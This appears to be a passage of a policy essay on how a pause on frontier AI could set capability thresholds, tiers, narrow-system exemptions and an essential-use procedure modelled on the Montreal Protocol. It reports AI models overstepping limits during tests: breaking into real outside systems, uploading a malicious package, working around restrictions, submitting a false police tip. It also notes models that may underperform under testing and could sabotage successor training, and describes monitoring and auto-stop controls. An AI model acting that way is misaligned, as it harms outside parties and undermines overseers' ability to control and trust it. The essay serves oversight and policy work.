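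A second kind of measure is the length of task a model can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that they now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold each year. At that rate, if a regulator set a threshold at 100 hours to leave a comfortable margin, models would reach it in about seven months.

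The time horizon is more relevant to autonomy and automated research than a benchmark average, because a model has to work alone for a long time to be dangerous in either way. But it is measured mostly on software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Much of research consists of choosing what to work on and noticing which results are important, which is harder to score. The time horizon also does not measure capabilities related to weapons. Whether a success rate of one half is high enough to matter depends on the danger, since it is too low for a model that runs a payroll but enough for a hacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

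Thresholds can also be based on tests of specific dangers. Testers may ask a model questions about growing a virus, have it attack a copy of a bank's network, or measure how much faster researchers work with its help. These tests come closest to measuring the harm a pause is meant to prevent, but they are slow and expensive, and they cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Most also measure only one step toward harm, so experts have to guess how much that step matters.

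A sensible rule would use both general measures and danger tests. A high score on the index or a long time horizon could trigger danger tests, whose results would decide the tier. A model trained on dangerous material should undergo these tests even if its general score is low.

### How well danger tests settle a case

Biology has the best evidence, because researchers have tested people as well as models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Models had been doing well on written biology tests for some time, so the result suggests that a good written score is not reliable evidence of practical help.

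But the trial doesn't show that today's models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Trials like this take months to organize and analyze, so the models they test will nearly always have been replaced by the time the results are ready. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect, and its participants were novices, not the well-funded team that Anthropic's higher threshold describes.

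Anthropic has had to judge its models without waiting for such trials. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with that judgment but doubts that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

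Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It relies instead on written arguments that the risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. A law could hardly be more exact without claiming false precision, so its effect would depend heavily on what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

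OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a useful precedent. On August 7, after a few days of testing, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It applied the stricter rules immediately and kept testing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker rules. A pause should likewise place a model in the stricter tier until its developer can show that it belongs in a lower one. NIH similarly started each class of experiment at its highest containment level.

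Outside reviewers can check a developer's argument, though they may not be able to settle whether it is correct. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR had access to unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

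In October METR reviewed a different claim, that as of July the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting on aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. But it called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing examples withheld from the public, it thought monitoring at the company was weaker than it had seemed.

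The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stops being valid as models improve. A pause would keep the argument valid for longer by holding abilities roughly where they are, provided that it also limited post-training. A model may also underperform when it is being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

### A cap on the models used for AI research

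A threshold can also restrict one use of a model without restricting others. Lifland and colleagues propose a cap that would allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Frontier companies could still sell their newest models to hospitals and law firms while their researchers worked with older ones.

The rule requires only a date, not a capability test. At recent rates of progress, a nine-month lag corresponds to about 10 points on Epoch AI's index, which would put today's cap in the low 160s. Nine months is also two and a half doublings of METR's time horizon, so if the best models can do 27-hour tasks, researchers would be limited to models that can do tasks of about five hours. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the rule would greatly reduce how much research a company could hand over to AI.

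Besides slowing progress, the cap is meant to give people nine months to study a new model before it can help train its successor. A model that does this work has an opportunity to sabotage it or to give the successor its own aims. During those nine months, people might discover a problem through ordinary commercial use, where a model's mistakes usually do less damage.

The date also creates a loophole, because a company could declare a model finished and then keep post-training it for nine months. Any substantial post-training would have to reset the date.

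During a frontier pause, companies would stop training stronger models, so after nine months the rule would permit researchers to use even the newest ones. The cap would then have no effect, just when AI research was one of the few remaining ways to make progress. Lifland and colleagues expect the permitted level to rise over time, which makes sense if the goal is a slower pace. A pause would instead need the freeze at a fixed level of ability that elifland and romeo describe.

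Enforcement depends on telling AI research apart from a company's other work. An engineer at a frontier company might use the same model to answer email, fix the billing system and design a training experiment. Auditors could classify a sample of the model's logs, but many cases would be doubtful. A simpler rule would give research staff access only to older models, whatever the task. Researchers would lose the newer models' help with routine work such as email, but there would be far fewer disputes over what counts as research.

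### Four illustrative tiers

A pause could attach conditions to each level of ability, just as NIH assigned a P level and an EK level to each class of experiment. The illustrative table below takes its weapons thresholds from Anthropic and its upper cyber threshold from OpenAI.

| Tier | What the model can do | Network access | Security of weights | Release | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds little to what people can already do with a search engine | No special limits | No special rules | Anyone may download it | Developer files test results; officials make spot checks |
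| 2 | Significantly helps people with basic training to make known weapons, or makes skilled hackers much faster | Danger tests offline; other connections logged | Protection against opportunistic thieves | Public use with filters; weights stay private | Outside testers examine it before release |
| 3 | Replaces rare weapons specialists, or breaks into well-defended systems unaided | Training and testing offline; approved connections in use | Protection against most state hackers | Public use with dangerous functions blocked; vetted users get more | Assessors work on site; regulator approves release |
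| 4 | Could replace a frontier company's researchers, or sabotage their work unnoticed | None | Strongest available | None | Regulator halts training and approves each use |

A model's most dangerous ability would determine its tier, so a model that was harmless in biology but could break into well-defended systems would be in tier 3. A model would have to meet every condition in its tier's row, because filters on a public website achieve little if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without them.

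Only tier 1 models would qualify for a low-hazard exemption without further conditions. A tier 2 model could qualify if its developer met the conditions in the tier 2 row. Existing tier 3 models could stay in use, but the rules would have to prevent post-training that made them more dangerous. A low-hazard exemption should not cover tier 4 models.

The release rule for tier 3 is fairly loose because models at that level, which would include OpenAI's Astra models, are already on the market. If tier 3 allowed no public use, a pause would begin by taking products away from customers, which most proposals try to avoid. Anthropic already exempts trusted users from some of its filters, and a hospital's security team could get fuller access in the same way.

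The security column follows Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside software. For the higher one, it recommends security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, a level meant to defeat most operations by leading state hackers.

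On-site review has started on a small scale. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment and its monitoring. A regulator's assessors would need a legal right to be there, rather than an invitation like the one OpenAI gave these groups.

### When models under test reached real systems

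The conditions in the network column can easily fail, as several companies found in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

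Anthropic blamed the models as well as the configuration. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

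An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what OpenAI changed afterward. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It paused all frontier work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with a path to the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

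These failures happened because someone had set up the barrier wrongly, which is the weakness Hutt had worried about in the NIH guidelines. The choice of tier had little to do with them, since the companies already knew that the models were good at hacking and were testing them for that reason. Requiring tests to run offline is therefore not enough. Before a test begins, somebody outside the team running it should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The safest arrangement is a machine with no physical connection to any network.

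Weak models can cause trouble too. On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

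Haiku 4.5 would probably be in tier 1 or 2, so its tier would not have kept it off the internet. That is tolerable if the worst result is a false tip, but the delay would be much more serious with a stronger model. The delay also suggests that developers in every tier should have to log what their models do online and report incidents within days.

Monitoring can limit the damage when a barrier fails. Under OpenAI's new system, automatic detectors check each step of a model's work and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system suspects a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November OpenAI described a faster response for its research environments. Its systems automatically stop a job if they detect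 that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The automatic stop is the more important of these changes, because a model that can break into systems unaided could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation used for the work it covers. A hospital could not easily afford that for a small model, which is a good reason to keep tier 1 free of such conditions. A frontier company could afford it, but would be tempted to exclude some of its work from monitoring to save money.

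Even a company with good rules may not follow them everywhere. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covers a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) with access to sensitive resources. A regulator that relies on a developer's description of its safeguards will miss cases like this unless the developer chooses to disclose them.

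### Why a computing limit has to come first

If a pause relied on capability thresholds alone, a model would always have to be built before it could be classified, which creates risks of its own. By the time OpenAI classified Astra, the model's weights were already on the company's servers, where a thief could have tried to copy them, and testing its abilities meant letting it attack things.

Officials therefore need a computing limit to decide whether a run may start. Amodei's proposal uses a computing threshold to determine which models need testing, and the EU's presumption works in a similar way. Under a pause, the limit would also have to forbid the largest runs.

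For permitted runs of moderate size, developers could stop at intervals and test the partly trained model. Perplexity is useful here because developers can measure it throughout pretraining. They would halt the run early if the model was learning faster than expected. But they could not use perplexity to work out which dangers to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a certain range of perplexity, but admits he does not know what they will be. Developers would also have to test again after post-training.

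Existing models don't have this timing problem, because their training is over. A government could start a pause by testing the strongest of them and assigning each to a tier. For open-weight models, the tests have to come before the developer publishes the weights. Testers should also post-train such a model for dangerous tasks, as a malicious user would, and judge it by how it performs afterward.

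Capability tests should be able to tighten the rules for a model but not to excuse a run above the computing limit. A model that proves dangerous should move up a tier even if its training run was small. Passing the tests should not spare a developer from punishment for exceeding the limit, because METR's reviews show that a favorable result deserves little confidence.

Nobody would test most models below the computing limit, and this gap matters most for specialized systems. A small model trained on virus genomes might use very little computation and be unable to write a sentence, so it would stay under every FLOP limit and score very low on a general index. It could still be dangerous in the hands of someone who knew how to use it. Officials would have to identify such models by their training data and intended use, and test them for the specific danger they pose.

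## Defining a narrow system so that a general one cannot qualify

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a hospital with a small tumor-detection model would never have to prove that the model is narrow. Larger projects would have to prove it. For example, a company training a driving system on millions of hours of video might need more than 10^24 FLOP. To allow that during a pause, the rules have to specify how a driving system differs from a chatbot.

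*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes narrow systems from general ones by their predictability. A chess program may play an unexpected move, but it will only play chess, whereas GPT-4 developed many abilities that its trainers had not predicted. Drafters can turn this difference into a rule by using the developer's stated purpose, the training data and methods, the range of abilities found in tests, or a list of approved applications.

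### Stated purpose

The treaty restricts research partly according to its purpose. It allows research "focused on specific applications," such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery or industrial automation, provided that the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" toward superintelligence. This condition matters more than the purpose, because without it the rule would exempt almost anything that a developer could describe as a product for one industry.

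Suppose a developer post-trains a frontier model on medical records and sells it to hospitals with a built-in instruction to discuss only medicine. Even if the developer is honest about the purpose, the weights still contain what the model learned about programming and chemistry, and the instruction is a weak barrier. Scher and colleagues point out that people can fairly easily write inputs that make today's frontier models produce what their developers tried to prevent.

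The EU's AI Act avoids this mistake because it defines a general-purpose model by the range of distinct tasks the model can perform competently, regardless of how the developer markets it.

A purpose test can also exclude harmless work from the exemption. For example, a physicist might train a mid-sized model on simulated data to study how neural networks learn. The physicist has no application in mind, so the work would not count as application-specific.

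### Training data and methods

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the treaty allows only techniques on an approved list. The list covers model design, the procedure for adjusting weights, data selection and generation, and post-training, but not prompting. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has no such list in its article on training.

The list does little to separate narrow systems from general ones. Developers can train the same kind of transformer on protein sequences or on the whole internet. A company could therefore build a general chatbot using only approved techniques, while a hospital group with a new way of reading scans would have to wait for approval even if its model could do nothing else. As the draft is worded, the list would also apply to exempt driving systems, because it covers every training run above 10^22 FLOP and the exemption clause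 does not waive it.

Training data is a better guide to how narrow a system is, since a model that has seen only road video and steering commands cannot write malware. But drafters would have to look at the variety of the data, not the number of training tasks. Aguirre notes that some people have called language models narrow because developers train them only to predict words. He considers this misleading, since a model needs many different abilities to predict text well.

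The rule would also have to cover every model used to build the final one. If inspectors looked only at the last stage of training, a frontier model post-trained on nothing but X-rays would seem narrow, and the rule would rely on the wrong feature, as the exemption for synthetic DNA did. Aguirre would count a parent model's computation toward the total for any model fine-tuned or distilled from it. A definition of narrow systems could treat data the same way, so that a model built on a chatbot would count as trained on all the chatbot's data.

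Requiring narrow training data would wrongly exclude some narrow systems. A driving company might start from a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, because dashboard video rarely shows unusual hazards such as a mattress on the highway. The finished system might still be able to do nothing but drive, despite its broad training data.

### Tested range

The phrase "across a broad range of domains or tasks" excludes narrow systems from the first definition in the bill by Sanders and Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the banned system only as one that exceeds human cognitive ability, and a law worded that way could ban chess programs.

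A developer's label does not affect the result of testing for range, but testers find only the abilities they manage to bring out. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to look for better attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model would not work on the problem, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that it could not do this kind of research.

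A researcher then sent a few short messages that mostly urged the model to look for original ideas. Within about a week, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though only on a weakened cipher with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Range tests at this level would be slow to grade and easy to get wrong.

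As with open-weight models, testers should post-train the system before they judge it. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill does not specify how much modification counts as easy, but if a pause limits computation, that limit is a natural figure to use. If anyone may use 10^22 FLOP without approval, testers should have 10^22 FLOP to post-train a supposedly narrow system on unrelated tasks. They could compare the result with a model trained from scratch on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. If the two perform about equally, any general ability people could get from the exempt system was already freely available. If the post-trained system is much better at writing code or answering chemistry questions, the original system was not narrow.

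A range test would still turn away some harmless systems, because a chatbot can be general without being good at anything.

### A list of approved applications

The treaty would let its technical body exempt "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities deemed safe." An exempt project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The exemption could also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

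Under the earlier draft, each exemption needed a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. Under the later one, the head of the technical body decides what is safe, and the exemption goes ahead unless the United States or China, initially the only council members, vetoes it. For ordinary training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the earlier draft treated 30 days without a reply as approval, whereas the later one requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The later draft makes exemptions easier to get and ordinary approval harder, which would give developers more reason to seek exemptions.

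The list's entries are broad enough to exempt the wrong projects. "Medical technology" could cover a program that reads scans, a general-purpose model for doctors, or a program that designs viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. "Safety evaluations" could cover training a forbidden model to find out how dangerous it is. The list also leaves out plenty of harmless work, such as weather forecasting, until somebody asks to have it added.

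Better entries would describe a system's inputs and outputs. An entry for software that receives camera and radar data and returns steering and braking commands would be hard to apply to a chatbot, while "self-driving vehicles" might cover a general-purpose model that talks to passengers and also drives.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, and they want to refine it so that it clearly leaves out spellcheckers and image recognition. They made it broad on purpose, because a treaty that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by some other method.

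### Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physicist, proposes regulating AI by how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, does things its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new tasks. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

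| Strong in | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with a permanent off switch |

A safety case is a written argument that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level. Aguirre would also prohibit models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

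The test allows for systems that are superhuman at one thing but pose little risk of taking over anything else. Aguirre counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as strong only in intelligence. But the test does not rank systems well for a frontier pause. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so its developer could train it without registering. An autonomous vehicle is strong in autonomy, and if it drives as well as an expert it is strong in intelligence too, so its developer would have to register the project and pay for audits. Those requirements may be sensible for a machine that can kill pedestrians, but a pause is meant to stop general-purpose systems from becoming more capable, so generality should carry more weight than autonomy or intelligence.

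"Narrow" can be a loose term. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strong in generality, but a regulator interested in dangerous abilities would probably call it narrow because it only plays games.

Aguirre also defines narrow AI separately for a proposed liability law. Developers of dangerous systems would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had not been careless. A developer could return to the ordinary rules with an approved safety case showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. A narrow system would need a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which its makers specifically designed and trained it. The word "fixed" is useful because it would exclude a system that a little post-training could broaden.

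### Why narrow does not mean safe

Aguirre thinks that for nearly any well-defined task, developers could probably train a narrow system to outperform people. Some well-defined tasks are harmful.

Biological design models are the clearest example. They learn from DNA or protein sequences in much the way a chatbot learns from text, and they can propose new sequences. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, released Evo 2, an open-weight model with 40 billion weights that had learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and here a token is one letter, so the run took roughly:

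6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about twice the treaty's limit, even though the model cannot hold a conversation. Its developers did not train it on the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants, but anyone with the weights could post-train it on them. Later in 2025, scientists used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and some of the designs worked. Those viruses are harmless to people, but the same method might produce harmful ones if the model had learned from human viruses.

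President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs that used mainly biological sequences if they exceeded 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit for other models. Applying the same ratio to the treaty would lower its ban from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP for biological models, which 16 H100s could reach in under 18 hours. Runs that small would be impractical for inspectors to monitor, so a rule based on training data would probably work better. Such a rule would require developers to register any model trained on the genomes of dangerous human viruses, whatever its size. NIH's exemption for E. coli K-12 has a similar exception for DNA from dangerous pathogens.

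The recent findings in cryptography are weaker evidence about narrow systems. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or specify whether the models were narrow or general. The models were probably general, because the companies describe the work as a check on what their models can do before release, and a tool built only for breaking ciphers is unlikely to be released to customers.

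Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's July results, was certainly general, since it also finds flaws in ordinary software. Besides the attack on weakened AES, it found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme not yet in use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who guided it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

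These results are mainly another reason to distrust a system's stated purpose, because a model sold for office work could have the same abilities. They also suggest that narrow systems could be dangerous. The attack on HAWK depended on a hidden symmetry in a mathematical object called a lattice, and a system trained only to prove theorems might be able to find such a symmetry.

A ban can reach narrow systems like these if it covers dangerous abilities separately from general intelligence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands." The official summary describes a milder provision, under which the new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities.

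### Four test cases

The table below applies each definition to four systems. "Narrow" means that the system would qualify for an exemption under that definition.

| System | Stated purpose | Training data, including earlier models | Tested range | Treaty's list of applications | Aguirre's strong properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Probably covered, as medical technology | Intelligence |
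| Driving system | Narrow | Narrow, unless built on a general model | Narrow | Covered by name | Autonomy; intelligence if it drives expertly |
| Small chat model post-trained for tutoring | Narrow | General | General | Not covered unless officials add it | Generality |
| Mathematics prover built on a frontier model | Narrow | General | General | Unclear | Generality and intelligence; probably autonomy |

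The definitions agree almost completely about the protein-structure model, which takes in a protein's sequence and returns a shape. An exemption for the model would be sound but would still need a danger test, because someone who had designed a new toxin could use the model to check whether it would fold properly.

The driving system also qualifies under most definitions. The definitions give different results if the company builds it on a general model of images and text. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the system kept that model's general abilities. If the company had cut away most of the original model and retrained the rest on driving, a range test with post-training might find none of them left. If the system could still discuss organic chemistry, the company would be asking for an exemption for a general-purpose system.

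The tutor should be legal because it is weak, not because of its purpose. It can explain fractions because it learned from a wide range of text, and it can also write poems and bad computer code. Training a model with a billion weights on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the treaty's lower limit, so the model would need no exemption. If the definition of "narrow" were stretched to include tutors, developers of much larger chatbots could claim the exemption by calling them tutors too. If the developer distilled the tutor from a frontier model, Aguirre's way of counting would put it far over the limit, but a test of its abilities would probably still show that it was weak.

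The prover causes the most serious disagreement. Its purpose is narrow, and its developer may have post-trained it on nothing but proofs. The treaty's list of exempt applications does not mention mathematics, but its rules on research leave "scientific discovery" unrestricted, so a lawyer could argue for or against exempting it. But the frontier model underneath is still general, and a prover that works unattended for days may be strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. It should not get a low-hazard exemption. If it could also find flaws in cryptography now in use, it would probably belong in the same tier as models that break into well-defended systems.

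### Combining the definitions

No single definition handles all four cases correctly, but a combination of training data, tested range and danger tests comes close. Before a large run, inspectors would check its data and the history of any model the developer planned to build on. A run that used general text or code, or started from a model trained on either, would not qualify automatically.

After training, outside testers would look for abilities beyond the declared tasks, including any that appear after 10^22 FLOP of post-training. They would also test for dangers specific to the system's field, such as knowledge of toxins in a protein model or the ability to attack ciphers in a prover built from scratch. The developer's stated purpose would guide the testers, and the exemption would cover only that purpose, but stating a narrow purpose would never be enough to qualify.

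Officials could then save time by keeping a list of approved applications. Once several driving systems had passed, they could list that kind of system by its inputs and outputs and skip some checks for the next one. They should not list an application merely because it is valuable, although the treaty's entry for medical technology makes that tempting.

Under this combination, the protein model and most driving systems would qualify, the tutor would not need to qualify, and the prover would fail before training began. Most of the remaining mistakes would be wrongful refusals. For example, a driving system might fail the data check because it had learned from captioned web pictures. Its developer could ask for an individual review, which would cause some delay. Household robots would be harder to classify. A robot that only folds laundry is narrow, but each new chore would widen its range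 a little, and at some point it would become a general-purpose system even though an inspector would have approved every update.

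## Granting exemptions for essential uses: the ozone treaty's procedure

If a government wanted a mathematics prover built on a frontier model during a pause, perhaps to find flaws in cryptography before attackers do, it would have to argue that it needed one. The members of the Montreal Protocol spent 20 years judging such arguments, mostly about asthma inhalers. The amount of CFCs they allowed for inhalers fell from thousands of tonnes a year to zero.

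### The ban and its dates

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage people's skin and eyes. The best-known chemicals that destroy ozone are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The protocol phases out CFCs, as well as halons, which put out fires, and solvents such as carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

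In 1992 the treaty's member countries, called parties, brought the deadlines forward. Developed countries had to stop producing halons by January 1, 1994, and CFCs and the two solvents by January 1, 1996. According to a US notice in the Federal Register (1994), the parties thought exemptions were important because of these earlier dates.

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs and needed no exemptions before then. South Africa asked for 246 tonnes of CFCs to make inhalers in 1999, but withdrew the request after it was reclassified as a developing country, according to *Annex VI*, the parties' list of exemptions for 1998 and 1999.

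The ban covers production and imports but not use. Anyone could keep using CFCs made before the deadline or recovered from old equipment, much as the draft AI treaty would let people keep using existing models.

### The tests in Decision IV/25

The parties adopted the rules for exemptions, *Decision IV/25*, at the same 1992 meeting. A use is essential only if it passes two tests. It must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, "encompassing cultural and intellectual aspects." There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. An existing substitute might therefore not count because it cost too much or because no health agency had approved it.

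The parties can permit new production of the chemical for a use that passes both tests only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and any emissions from it. The parties must also judge that existing or recycled stocks are too small or too impure to meet the need, bearing in mind what developing countries require.

Halons show how much the condition about stocks can matter. US law allowed exemptions for halons that protect aircraft from fire, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never granted one. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) explains that most uses had alternatives and that existing stocks were large enough for the rest.

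The parties gave laboratory and analytical work a general exemption, so laboratories did not have to go through this process. The parties later removed a few uses from that exemption, including forensic fingerprinting and tests for oil in water. They also created a separate exemption, with its own criteria, for the pesticide methyl bromide.

### From a company's request to an authorization

A company had to persuade its own government to nominate a use, because it could not apply to the parties directly. The *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005), from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), gives January 31 as the deadline for nominations to be decided that year. TEAP is a body of outside experts with six specialist committees. Its medical committee reviewed the requests for inhalers and could question experts the nominating government had named.

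By April 30 the panel either recommended a request or reported that it was "unable to recommend" it. A working group of the parties discussed the report, and the parties decided at their annual meeting. They authorized a specific quantity of a specific chemical for a specific period, sometimes with conditions. The government then divided the quantity among its companies, which still had to find a manufacturer willing to supply them.

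For 2005, this process took more than two and a half years. The United States nominated its quantity in January 2003, and the parties approved 1,902 tonnes that November. EPA proposed shares for each company in December 2004, but had to publish a correction because it had listed Armstrong Pharmaceuticals at 29 tonnes instead of 270.9. The final rule, which allocated 1,820.48 tonnes to six companies, took effect on August 19, 2005, when the year was more than half over.

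In an emergency, the treaty's secretariat, part of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), could consult the panel and approve up to 20 tonnes without waiting for the annual meeting. *Decision XXII/4* of 2010 records that the secretariat allowed the Dominican Republic 1.832 tonnes of one CFC for making medical devices. A year later, in *Decision XXIII/2*, the parties endorsed an emergency grant of six tonnes to Mexico for inhalers.

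The panel's advice was not binding, but the parties usually followed it. The panel's independence is open to question, because the people who know most about these chemicals often work with the companies that make or use them. Members must declare their interests every year. The declarations published this year list a co-chair of the committee for medical and chemical uses under a Chinese fluorine industry association (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 2026).

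The panel and the parties turned down some requests. In 1995 Poland offered to accept an exemption for 1996 alone and never apply for that use again. Canada objected that this would set a bad precedent, and the parties struck out both the Polish request and a Russian one, according to the secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Three years later Canada asked for CFCs to launch seven new inhalers. The panel would not recommend the request, partly because Canada had not justified the quantities.

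### Asthma inhalers, 1996 to 2015

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurized can that sprays a measured dose of a drug into the lungs. For decades the propellant was a CFC. In the late 1990s manufacturers worldwide used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make about 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each, according to the European Commission's phase-out strategy (1998). Almost no patient could have switched to a different propellant when the ban began, because the first inhaler to use a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which does not harm ozone, had gone on sale in Britain only in 1994, and it contained a single drug, salbutamol.

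In *Decision VII/28* (1995), the parties authorized CFCs for inhalers for the years 1996 to 2001. But the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) was to review the quantities every year and whether the CFCs were still needed every two years, and governments had to reassign or destroy any surplus. In 1998 several governments asked for quantities for years as late as 2004. TEAP recommended only those for 1999 and 2000.

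The European Union's authorization for 1997 was 6,637 tonnes, according to the secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*. It fell to 5,000 tonnes for 1999, when the United States was authorized 3,906. The table below gives later quantities in tonnes.

| Year | European Union | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3,928 | 2,975 | 378 | None needed |
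| 2005 | 1,030 | 1,902 | 336 | None needed |
| 2009 | 22 | 282 | 248 | None needed |
| 2010 | 0 | 92 | 212 | 972 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 212 | 741 |
| 2012 | 0 | 0 | 212 | 532 |
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 212 | 235 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 183 |

The European figure for 2004 is high because the parties approved quantities for that year at two successive meetings.

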